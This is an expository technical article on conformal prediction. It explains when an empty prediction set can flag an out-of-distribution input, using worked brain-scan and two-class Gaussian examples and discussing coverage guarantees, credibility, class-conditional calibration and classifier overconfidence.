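# Empty prediction sets as a signal that an input is out of distribution

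## Prediction sets and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers return one label for each input, but some return a prediction set, which contains every label that fits the input well enough. The set may contain several labels, one label or none. An empty set may mean that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), or of a kind that the training data did not contain, and that a person should look at it. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) uses empty sets this way, to mean "I don't know". Whether this inference is sound depends on how the set is built, and the usual way is a statistical method called conformal prediction.

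### Why an ordinary classifier always has an answer

A hypothetical classifier labels brain scans as healthy, Alzheimer's disease or multiple sclerosis (MS). For each scan, its last layer computes one number per class, called a logit, which is higher the more the scan's features point to that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier always returns the label with the largest probability, so it cannot answer "none of these". That probability is always at least a third, because the three add up to one.

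The division also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because only the differences between logits matter. A scan with weak evidence for every class can therefore get the same probabilities as a scan with strong evidence.

Better training would not fix this. Softmax probabilities estimate p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, which equals p(x|y)p(y)/p(x) by Bayes' rule. The term p(x|y) is how common inputs like x are within class y, p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is how common such inputs are overall. Hechtlinger and colleagues point out that, because of the division by p(x), the classifier's probabilities do not reflect how rare the input is. Suppose typical scans have a density near 1 within their class, while one odd scan has a density of 10⁻⁹ among healthy scans and 10⁻¹² in each of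 the other two classes. If the three classes are equally common, the correct probability of "healthy" is 0.998, even though the scan is extremely unusual for a healthy person too.

Hechtlinger and colleagues show the effect using only sepal and petal lengths from the Iris data, a classic set of measurements from three species of flower. A support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes, assigned almost the whole plane to a single species, including large areas with no data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a point according to the closest examples, divided the plane into two half-planes with an endless strip between them. Both classifiers assigned probabilities near one to their predictions in the empty areas, even though those predictions disagreed.

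### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is familiar if it comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the held-out labelled data used to construct the prediction sets. It is OOD if it comes from any other distribution, which can happen in several ways. The brain-scan classifier might receive a scan of a stroke patient when stroke is a novel class, meaning that the training data had no examples of it and every label on the list is wrong. A hospital might buy another scanner and send in a scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease. The class is known and a correct label exists, but the classifier may not identify it in an image with unfamiliar contrast. A faulty file might contain only noise, in which case no label could be right even in principle.

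Researchers disagree over whether the scan from the new scanner should be flagged. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents an OOD detector for images, distinguishes semantic shift (new classes) from covariate shift (known classes with a changed appearance). It counts only semantic shift as OOD, reasoning that the classifier should be able to handle a change in appearance. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a collection of medical imaging benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that medical training data is often too scarce for a model to learn to handle every device, so detecting an unfamiliar device can be more useful than trying to handle it.

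One of Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmarks resembles the example above. They trained a classifier on one type of MRI scan to distinguish cognitively normal people from Alzheimer's patients, and held back all such scans from one scanner model, the Siemens Vision, to test covariate shift. Scans with stroke lesions or large brain tumours served as near-OOD data, which resembles the familiar data, and MRI scans of the heart and abdomen served as far-OOD data. They also counted CT scans of the same subjects as near-OOD. The labels "normal" and "Alzheimer's" still apply to those scans, but brain atrophy is harder to see on CT, and nobody could expect a model trained on MRI to classify them reliably.

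The CT case shows why a clear boundary is hard to define. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) places covariate shifts on a continuum, from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and acknowledges that the field has no agreed boundary. The broad definition is more natural for prediction sets because their statistical guarantee can fail under any change of distribution, whether or not the classes change. A drawback is that an alarm can be correct under this definition even when the patient has a well-known disease.

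Some OOD inputs are far harder to detect than others. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared detectors on three kinds of image: those unrelated to the task (handwritten digits, photographs, random noise), those taken or prepared wrongly (a chest X-ray from the side, for a model of frontal views), and properly taken images of a disease absent from training. For the third kind, they trained on ten chest conditions and kept four others, such as a collapsed lung, for the test. Many detectors handled the first two kinds adequately. On the unseen diseases, in both of the chest X-ray experiments, no detector was significantly more accurate than chance across all repeated trials. Detectors have advanced since 2020, but this order of difficulty is plausible because a new disease alters a small part of an otherwise ordinary X-ray, whereas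 noise alters all of it. A detector's success rate on noise is therefore a poor guide to its success on new classes.

### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes an explosion of interest over the last ten years or so. The original form repeats its computations for every label that it tries out on a new input, which is expensive if it means retraining a neural network. The most widely used form, split conformal prediction, avoids this by dividing the labelled data in two. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, need only a few lines of code for it. The steps are these:

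1. Train the classifier on one part of the labelled data. The other part, n examples that the classifier has never seen, is the calibration set.
2. Choose a score, a number s(x, y) that measures how badly input x fits label y. A common choice is one minus the softmax probability of y. Compute the score of each calibration example for its true label.
3. Choose the error level α, the rate at which the true label may be missing from the set. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
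4. For a new input, compute the score of every label on the list and keep each label that scores at or below the threshold.

The last step treats each label separately, so nothing in it ensures that at least one label passes.

Suppose the brain-scan classifier has 19 calibration examples and α is 0.10. Then (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Say this score is 0.55. A label's score is one minus its probability, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.45 to enter the set. Three new scans give the following results.

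| Probabilities (healthy, Alzheimer's, MS) | Scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.93, 0.97 | healthy |
| 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.52, 0.54, 0.94 | healthy, Alzheimer's |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 | empty |

An ordinary classifier would have answered "healthy" for all three scans. The prediction set contains one label for the clear case, two for the close call between two diagnoses, and none for the last scan, where the probability is spread so evenly that no label reaches 0.45.

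The same sets can be computed from p-values, which some authors prefer. A label's p-value is the share of n + 1 scores, the n calibration scores and the new input's score for that label, that are at least as high as the new score. A label stays in the set if its p-value exceeds α. With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.10, the p-value must be at least 3/20, so at least two calibration scores must be as high as the label's own. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as testing, for each label, the hypothesis that it is the true one. The largest p-value over all labels is the input's credibility, and the set is empty exactly when credibility is at or below α.

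### What the guarantee covers

For a familiar input, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This coverage guarantee holds for any classifier, any score and any number of calibration examples. If the new scan is no different in kind from the 19 calibration scans, and no two scores tie, the score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are put in order. The true label enters the set if its score takes one of the first 18 places, which has probability 18/20, or 0.90. For other values of n and α, the rounding can raise coverage above 1 − α, by at most 1/(n+1).

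Examples are "no different in kind" if they are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the sequence has the same joint distribution. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives this definition formally and states that exchangeable examples have exchangeable scores, which the counting argument needs. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. So are cards from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes what can come next, so exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes exchangeability as the one property that conformal prediction fundamentally requires.

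In practice the assumption breaks easily. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a disease classifier that is calibrated on equal numbers of infant and adult MRI scans and then used where 95% of patients are adults. If the ratio between the old and new input frequencies is known, one can correct for the change by giving more weight to calibration examples whose inputs are more common under the new conditions. This correction assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. It does not help with a novel class, because no prediction set can contain a label that is not on the classifier's list. For OOD inputs in general, the guarantee does not ensure that the set contains the right label, nor does it make an empty set likely.

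The guarantee also holds whether or not the score is good. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random samples of the labels, large enough to contain the true one as often as promised but useless. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call the choice of score the most important decision in the procedure. That choice also determines which inputs get an empty set.

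Even for familiar inputs, the guaranteed coverage of 1 − α is an average over all possible calibration sets. Coverage with a user's one set may be higher or lower. For continuous scores, Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage as Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.10, this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. The brain-scan classifier could easily cover only 84% of familiar scans, or as many as 96%. With 1,000 calibration examples, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%.

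The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so statisticians call it marginal coverage. If one patient in ten has MS, sets that always contain the right label for everybody else and never for MS patients still reach 90% coverage. Class-conditional calibration rules this out. It groups the calibration examples by their true class, computes a separate threshold for each group, and compares the new input's score for each label with that label's threshold. The error level then holds within every class, so at least 90% of MS patients get a set that includes MS. Coverage of 90% for each individual input would be better still, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that this is impossible in full generality.

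Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more calibration data. At α = 0.10, each class needs at least nine calibration examples. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the label must be included in every prediction set to keep the guarantee. A single rare class with eight examples would therefore prevent any set from being empty, however unfamiliar the input.

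### Measuring detection

Testing whether empty sets can flag OOD inputs requires both familiar and OOD inputs. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Making a detector more sensitive raises both rates. With empty sets, this means increasing α, which lowers the score threshold and leaves more sets empty for both kinds of input.

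Two common measures avoid dependence on one chosen setting. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, is the probability that the detector rates a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the setting where the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, so lower is better. Some benchmarks swap the roles of OOD and familiar inputs in FPR95. Gutbrod and colleagues, for example, use the setting at which 95% of the familiar data passes as familiar, and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. The two versions can differ widely for the same detector, so comparing results across papers is only safe after checking which version each one uses.

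### Ambiguity and distance

Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than conformal prediction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such classifiers, separates two reasons for declining: the input is ambiguous, for example because it lies where classes overlap, or it is too unlike the training data. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, dealt with ambiguity. His rule declines whenever the largest class probability falls below a threshold, and it gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections when the class probabilities are known. Herbei and Wegkamp returned to this kind of rejection in 2006. Dubuisson and Masson proposed distance rejection in 1993, which declines when the input is far from all classes, as measured by a low overall density p(x). Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier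 (1999) used both rules in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*. They had data from a fresh converter and from one so worn that it reached the emission limit, but from none in between. Their system treated a reading as ambiguous if neither class reached a probability of 0.7, and as unknown if its density was below 0.02. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues apply the same division to prediction sets with two classes, interpreting a set with both labels as ambiguity and an empty set as novelty. In the brain-scan example, however, the set was empty because the largest class probability was too low, which is Chow's condition for ambiguity.

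## What it means for every label to be rejected

With K classes, an empty set means each of the K labels failed its own test. Statistical theory gives an upper limit on how often this happens with familiar inputs, but no lower limit for OOD inputs.

### One test per label

Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, write the p-value of label y for input x as

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

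The added 1 counts the new input's own score. The brain scan that got an empty set earlier had scores of 0.60 for healthy, 0.65 for Alzheimer's and 0.75 for MS. The threshold of 0.55 was the 18th smallest of 19 calibration scores, so only one calibration score lies above it. If that score is 0.70, the p-values are (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10 for both healthy and Alzheimer's, and (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05 for MS. None of these p-values exceeds α = 0.10, so the set is empty.

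The scan's credibility is the largest of these p-values, 0.10, so comparing it with α is enough to tell whether the set is empty.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* explains that each test attaches a trial label to the new input, adds the pair to the earlier examples, and checks whether the completed data could be exchangeable. A label can get a low p-value because it is wrong, or because the input comes from another distribution and would look odd even with its correct label. When every label is rejected, either the true label is missing from the list, which also makes the input OOD, or the true label was rejected too, because the input is OOD in some other way or by chance.

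### The limit on false alarms

Chance is the only one of these explanations available for a familiar input, and its probability is at most α. The proof is short. A familiar input has a true label, which is on the list. By the coverage guarantee, the p-value of that label is at or below α with probability at most α. An empty set requires every p-value to be at or below α, including this one. Empty sets therefore cannot be more common than failures of the true label:

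P(empty set) ≤ P(true label's p-value ≤ α) ≤ α.

*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) states the same limit in terms of credibility, which is α or below for at most a fraction α of familiar inputs.

Testing every label requires no correction for multiple tests, because the alarm goes off only if all the tests reject. For a familiar input, one of the tested labels is true, and that label's test alone keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. This holds whether the classifier has three classes or 1,000, and even if nobody knows which label is true. The usual correction, which makes each test stricter, would be needed if a single rejection could set off the alarm. In 1,000 independent tests of true hypotheses at the 5% level, about 50 would reject by chance, so a false alarm would be almost certain.

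The rate of empty sets can be well below α, the allowed rate of missing the true label, because a set that misses the true label may still contain wrong ones. Hechtlinger and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they allowed their sets to miss the true label half the time, about a quarter of the sets were empty, and the other misses contained only wrong labels.

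The limit on how often familiar scans get empty sets is, like coverage, an average over possible calibration sets. If the user's 19 calibration examples happen to give 84% coverage instead of 90%, up to 16% of familiar scans could get empty sets.

### No minimum for the detection rate

The proof relies on the true label's score being equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. For an OOD input, no label's score is guaranteed to have this property, so the p-values can be high or low, depending on how the score behaves on inputs unlike those in the calibration set.

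Scores that satisfy the same limit on false alarms can have very different detection rates, as three possible scores for the brain-scan classifier show. Suppose the first rates "healthy" as an excellent fit for every CT scan. No CT scan then gets an empty set, so the detection rate is zero. Suppose the second measures the distance to the nearest training scan of each class, and CT scans lie far from all of them. Every CT scan then gets an empty set. The third ignores the image and assigns an independent random number to each label. With α = 0.10 and a large calibration set, each of the three labels is rejected about one time in ten, so all three are rejected together for about one scan in 1,000. This rate is the same for familiar and OOD scans, so an empty set doesn't help tell them apart.

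Out-of-distribution inputs are also harder to detect when there are many classes, because every test must reject. If each class's score and threshold don't depend on the other classes, adding a class can only make empty sets rarer. An unfamiliar image that fits none of the existing classes might fit the new one.

### Credibility and confidence

In the early conformal literature, each prediction came with two numbers, confidence and credibility. Both go back at least to *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998). *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) defines confidence as one minus the second-largest p-value, so it is high when all the alternatives to the predicted label fit badly. Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is high when the predicted label fits well.

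The difference is clearest with two classes. The table below assumes 999 calibration examples, which allow p-values in steps of 0.001.

| p-values of the two labels | Confidence | Credibility | Set at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.60 | one label |
| 0.30 and 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.30 | both labels |
| 0.004 and 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.004 | empty |

The first input fits one label and not the other. The second fits both about equally well, so confidence is low. The third fits neither, yet it has the highest confidence, because confidence depends only on the worse-fitting label. For the third input, a system that had to return a single label would report 99.7% confidence in it, even though both labels were rejected. It would choose that label based on the small difference between 0.004 and 0.003.

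Saunders and colleagues describe a milder case, an example with p-values of 0.3 and 0.05, as "strange" under either label. To test the idea, they trained a support vector machine on 500 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service to separate eights from everything else, and tried it on 100 more. It made three mistakes, all on eights. Confidence in the three wrong answers was 95%, 96% and 99%, but credibility was only 4.6%, 4.5% and 0.8%. They suggest rejecting predictions with low credibility, using a stricter cut-off where mistakes are more serious.

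The experiment supports using credibility to catch errors. It is weak evidence that credibility can detect out-of-distribution inputs, because eights were one of the two training classes and the three digits were only hard to read. Saunders and colleagues also don't report how many correct predictions had equally low credibility, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Gammerman and Vovk interpret low credibility more broadly, as a sign that either the training data were not a random sample or the new input is unlike them, for example when a classifier trained on digits receives a letter. They add that an unusually written digit would also cause low credibility. They advise trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not low, for instance not below 5%.

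### How sets shrink as the error level rises

An empty set shows only that credibility is at or below α. The p-values give more information, because they determine the set at every error level. Gammerman and Vovk print the full list of p-values for two test cases. The first is a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis, dyspepsia, had a p-value of 80.56%, and the next highest was cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) at 5.72%. The second is a handwritten 6 that the classifier took for a 4. Its highest p-values were 1.43% for 4 and 1.07% for 2, and the correct label had 0.38%.

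| Error level α | Labels for the patient | Labels for the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 8 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| 1% | 5 | 2 |
| 5% | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 81% | 0 | 0 |

Raising the error level α can remove labels but never add them, so every set is empty at a high enough α. The patient's set narrows to the correct diagnosis and stays there until α passes 80%. The digit's set goes from all ten labels to none as α rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. Neither the digit's confidence of 98.93% nor its empty set at 5% shows this. Gammerman and Vovk therefore warn against looking at a single error level. An input whose set is empty at 5% can still have a useful prediction at 1%, though this digit's set at 1% contained only 2 and 4, both wrong.

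### The error budget

Some empty sets appear on familiar inputs because the classifier is more accurate than the chosen coverage requires. Suppose that all classes share one threshold, that coverage is exactly 1 − α, and that the classifier's first choice, the label with the lowest score, is wrong for a share e of familiar inputs. Because the threshold is shared, labels enter the set in order of score, lowest first, so any set that isn't empty contains the first choice.

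Now consider the familiar inputs whose sets miss the true label, which are a share α of the total. For at most a share e, the first choice was wrong. For the rest, at least α − e, the first choice was the true label. A set that misses its own first choice must be empty. So

P(empty set) ≥ α − e.

A similar argument gives a minimum for sets with several labels. The first choice is wrong for a share e of inputs. At most a share α of inputs have sets that miss the true label. The remainder, at least e − α, have sets that contain the true label even though it was not the first choice. Such a set also contains the first choice, so it has at least two labels:

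P(several labels) ≥ e − α.

If a classifier has 99% accuracy and α = 5%, then out of 10,000 familiar scans, 500 sets must miss the true label, but the classifier gets only 100 scans wrong. Between 400 and 500 sets (4% to 5%) must therefore be empty, and the classifier's first choice was correct for at least 400 of those scans. If accuracy is instead 70% and α = 10%, the first choice is wrong for 3,000 scans, but only 1,000 sets may miss the true label, so at least 2,000 sets (20%) must contain several labels.

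A more accurate classifier can produce more false alarms. If accuracy rises from 95% to 99% while α stays at 5%, the minimum share of familiar scans with empty sets rises from zero to 4%. Lowering α to 1% brings this minimum back to zero, but OOD inputs must then fit every label worse to get an empty set. These figures assume coverage of exactly 1 − α, which is nearly true on average with a large calibration set. With 999 examples and no ties, average coverage is at most 0.1 percentage points above 1 − α.

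The shared threshold matters more because, with separate thresholds, the first choice can miss a strict threshold while a less likely label meets a lenient one. A set can then exclude a correct first choice without being empty, so the lower bound of α − e no longer holds, though the upper bound of α does.

The same accounting can estimate how often single-label sets are wrong. With two classes, an empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does, so single-label sets account for the remaining errors. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate of single-label sets as (α − P(empty set)) / P(single label). Suppose 1,000 familiar scans at α = 10% yield 60 empty sets, 900 single labels and 40 sets with both. About 100 sets should miss the true label. Since 60 are empty, that leaves about 40 errors among the 900 single labels, or 4.4%. This estimate needs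 no true labels for the new scans. If the batch had 130 empty sets instead, the estimate would be negative, which would suggest that some scans were OOD or that the calibration set had given lower coverage than intended.

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, describe an extreme case that they consider unusual in practice. If α is 20% and 20% of the prediction sets are empty, the empty sets account for all the allowed errors, so most of the other predictions are probably correct.

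### Warning or defect?

Researchers have disagreed about whether empty sets are useful. In *Universal Well-Calibrated Algorithm for On-line Classification*, Vovk (2002) wanted more of them. An empty set always counts as an error, but he argued that it is also a sign that an input looks very different from earlier ones. Since the total error rate is fixed at α, it is better for errors to be empty sets, which serve as warnings, than wrong labels. His ideal method first makes sets with several labels as rare as possible, and then makes empty sets as common as possible. He suggested calling an input "untypical" if its set is empty at 95% coverage, and "highly untypical" if it is empty even at 99%.

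Vovk also identified a critical error level, equal to the error rate of the best possible classifier. Below this level, some prediction sets must contain several labels, while above it the ideal method produces some empty sets and none with several labels. An empty set always counts as an error, so empty sets supply the errors allowed beyond the best classifier's rate. Gammerman and Vovk saw the same pattern on the postal digits at α = 2.5%, where sets with several labels had stopped appearing and occasional empty sets had begun to appear.

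However, his mathematics does not fit his interpretation well. Turning a single-label set into an empty one replaces a possible error with a certain one. This adds the least expected error when the label was likely to be wrong anyway, so the ideal method leaves a set empty where even the most probable label has a low probability. Such inputs are ambiguous but need not be outliers, since they may lie between two classes in a region full of training examples. The postal digits were also in random order, so no input was out of distribution, and any empty set was a false alarm if read as an OOD signal.

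Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, treated empty sets as a problem to fix. They give three causes: a high error level, well-separated classes, and anomalies that fit no class. Only the last involves OOD inputs. In the first two cases, an empty set means that the user could have set a higher coverage level. They illustrate this with three overlapping bell-shaped classes in the plane. The inputs stay the same, but the region where the set is empty at α = 0.20 is smaller at 0.10 and gone at 0.05, while the areas with several labels grow.

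Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to eliminate empty sets. The simpler one gives each empty set the label that an ordinary classifier predicts. The other gradually relaxes the class thresholds, adding as few labels as possible, until no set is empty. They recommend the second when finding ambiguous inputs matters, because it can reveal ambiguous areas inside the region where sets were empty. Both methods also remove empty sets as a warning of anomalies.

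Other methods remove the warning as a side effect. Angelopoulos and Bates describe adaptive prediction sets, which add labels from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a threshold, and they modify the rule so that the set always includes at least one label. Chau and colleagues use measures of uncertainty that require the largest p-value to be exactly 1, so they raise it to 1 for every input. This turns each empty set into a set with one label. P-values of 0.004 and 0.003 would become 1 and 0.003, which makes the first label look clearly correct. Chau and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest reporting credibility separately. A user who never sees an empty set should therefore first check whether the software can produce one.

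Hechtlinger and colleagues took the opposite view from Sadinle and colleagues, although Wasserman co-wrote both papers. Hechtlinger's group kept empty sets as a feature but changed the score so that a set would be empty when the input was rare within every class.

### Classes with too few calibration examples

Under class-conditional calibration, a single class with too few calibration examples prevents any prediction set from being empty. If class k has n_k calibration examples, its smallest possible p-value is 1/(n_k + 1), and when this is above α, label k is included in every set. With 15 examples, the smallest p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so at α = 0.05 every set contains that label, even when the input is far out of distribution.

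To avoid this, every class needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, which is 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. A stricter limit on false alarms therefore requires more labelled data. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.01, a user would need at least 99,000 labelled examples beyond those used for training. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) sets the threshold to infinity for classes with fewer examples, which has the same effect as the p-value rule.

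Such classes are common in datasets with rare categories. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) report that the median class has only three held-out examples in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, and two in iNaturalist-2018, which covers many kinds of organism. At α = 0.05, at least half of the classes in either collection would be in every prediction set.

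Small classes can instead use the threshold computed from all classes together. This makes empty sets possible again but removes the guarantee for each small class. Octadion and colleagues predict a threshold for each class from the weights of the classifier's last layer, so even a class with no calibration examples gets a finite threshold. On ImageNet classes without calibration data, this raised the coverage of the worst-covered class by 0.058 with sets of the same average size. The method guarantees coverage only on average over classes, and they did not test it for OOD detection.

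When a class has close to the minimum number of calibration examples, its test works but is unreliable. With 19 examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores, so a label is rejected only if the input fits it worse than every calibration example did. A single mislabelled example with a very high score could let almost any input into that class. The threshold can also be too strict. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) calculates that a class with ten calibration examples and a target of 90% has about an 11% chance of coverage below 80%. With hundreds of classes that small, dozens would probably have coverage below 80%, and inputs from those classes would be more likely to get empty sets.

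## Sets built from class probabilities

The brain-scan example used a common score, one minus the softmax probability of the label. Like several other popular scores, it depends on the input only through the estimated class probabilities, p(y|x). Whether a set built from one of these scores is empty depends on how confident the classifier is, which can have little to do with how unusual the input is. Of the two best-known scores, one gives empty sets to the inputs with the least confident predictions, while the other, in its randomised form, gives them to the inputs with the most confident predictions.

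### The least ambiguous classifier

The method of Sadinle and colleagues, the least ambiguous set-valued classifier (LAC), keeps every label whose probability passes a threshold. Let q̂ be the score threshold from calibration. A label stays in the set if 1 − p(y|x) ≤ q̂, or equivalently if p(y|x) ≥ 1 − q̂. Every label has to clear the same bar, so the set is empty exactly when the most probable label fails to clear it:

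max p(y|x) < 1 − q̂.

In the brain-scan example q̂ was 0.55, so the bar was 0.45, and the third scan's most probable label reached only 0.40.

A standard way to detect OOD inputs is to flag those whose maximum softmax probability is below a threshold. An LAC set is empty under the same condition, with the threshold set by conformal calibration. Calibration does not change how inputs are ranked, so it cannot make the detector better at separating familiar inputs from OOD ones. Because the threshold is calculated from the probabilities of the true labels, it controls coverage, while the false-alarm rate can be anywhere from zero to α. To flag 5% of familiar inputs, one could instead use the 5th percentile of their maximum probabilities, which requires no labels.

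In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) show that the false-alarm rate can vary with α. They used three networks to sort images of cervical cells into four classes. On 438 familiar test images, LAC gave no empty sets at α = 5% or 10% with any network. At α = 20%, the average set held 0.92 to 0.95 labels, so at least 5% to 8% of the sets were empty.

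A prediction set can never be empty when the threshold 1 − q̂ is at most 1/K, because the largest of K class probabilities is always at least 1/K. Sadinle and colleagues ran into this case when they used body measurements to sort abalones, a kind of sea snail, into three age groups that overlap heavily. At 90% coverage the threshold was 0.217, which is below one third, so even measurements that no abalone could have would get at least one label.

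With a separate threshold for each class, no set can be empty if the thresholds add up to 1 or less, because the class probabilities add up to 1. For the abalones, the three thresholds at 90% coverage were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.22, a total of 0.65, so no set could be empty. For the Iris flowers, which are much easier to tell apart, the thresholds at 98% coverage were 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660, a total of 2.244, and some regions had empty prediction sets. An accurate classifier gives most true labels a high probability, which raises the thresholds.

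LAC is popular because, if the class probabilities are correct, it produces the smallest sets on average for a given coverage. The reason it does so also explains why it is a poor outlier detector. Including label y for inputs near x adds to coverage in proportion to p(x, y), which is how often x and y occur together, and adds to the average set size in proportion to p(x), which is how often x occurs. The average set is therefore smallest when it includes the pairs with the highest ratio p(x, y)/p(x), which equals p(y|x). A rare input adds little to coverage but also little to the average size, so its rarity doesn't affect which labels are included.

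### An example with two classes

Suppose each input is a single number x, and two classes are equally common. Inputs of the left class follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and inputs of the right class follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of the right class is

p(right|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x)).

To keep the example free of estimation error, assume that the classifier knows this formula and that the calibration set is very large.

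At α = 5%, the prediction set must contain the true label 95% of the time. In the right-hand class, 95% of inputs lie above x = 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, where p(right|x) is 0.81. The threshold is therefore 0.81, and the set is empty when |x| < 0.36. At α = 1%, the same calculation gives x = 2 − 2.326 = −0.326 and a threshold of 0.21. This is below 1/2, so no set can be empty, and inputs with |x| < 0.33 get both labels.

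| Input x | Largest class probability | Set at α = 5% | Set at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | empty | left, right |
| 2 | 0.9997 | right | right |
| 20 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | right | right |

The input x = 20 is 18 standard deviations from the nearer class mean, yet its prediction set contains one label at both levels. Its score is lower than that of any realistic calibration example, so its credibility is 1, the maximum. If all the OOD inputs in a batch lay near 20, a detector that flagged low credibility would rank them as less suspicious than nearly every familiar input, and its AUROC would be close to zero.

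The inputs with empty sets, by contrast, are not especially rare. About 4% of familiar inputs get an empty set at α = 5%, and inputs near 0 are twice as common as inputs near 4, which get a single label. Hechtlinger and colleagues object that probability-based sets are most likely to be empty where all classes are equally probable, even though a set should contain every label there.

The rule would still detect some novel classes. If a third class had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 92% of its inputs would get empty sets at α = 5%. The rule would detect this class because it lies between the known classes, but would miss a new class beyond either of them.

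With two classes, LAC also cannot produce both empty sets and two-label sets at the same error level. An input can get both labels only if the two probability thresholds add up to at most 1, and it can get neither only if they add up to more than 1. At any one level, ambiguous inputs get either both labels or none, so this score cannot support Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' reading of two-class sets, in which both labels mean ambiguity and an empty set means novelty.

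### Confidence far from the training data

If only these two classes existed, an input at x = 20 would almost certainly belong to the one on the right, so its label is not an error in estimating p(y|x). Neural networks, however, can be just as confident on inputs where nothing justifies that confidence.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a large family of networks. A ReLU network repeatedly computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. This divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps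 growing and the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, as long as no two logits have the same linear part within a region. Hein and colleagues consider a violation of this condition hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

Adjusting the output afterwards does not help. Hein and colleagues point out that when all logits are divided by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, the gap between them still grows. Conformal calibration has the same weakness because it only changes the threshold, and a probability that tends to 1 eventually exceeds any threshold below 1.

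The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues' approach can still produce images that get highly confident predictions. Networks also differ in how confident they are on unfamiliar images. Hagos and colleagues tested their three networks on noisy cell images and on bone marrow cells, and found that the change in set size depended on the network, not on the conformal score.

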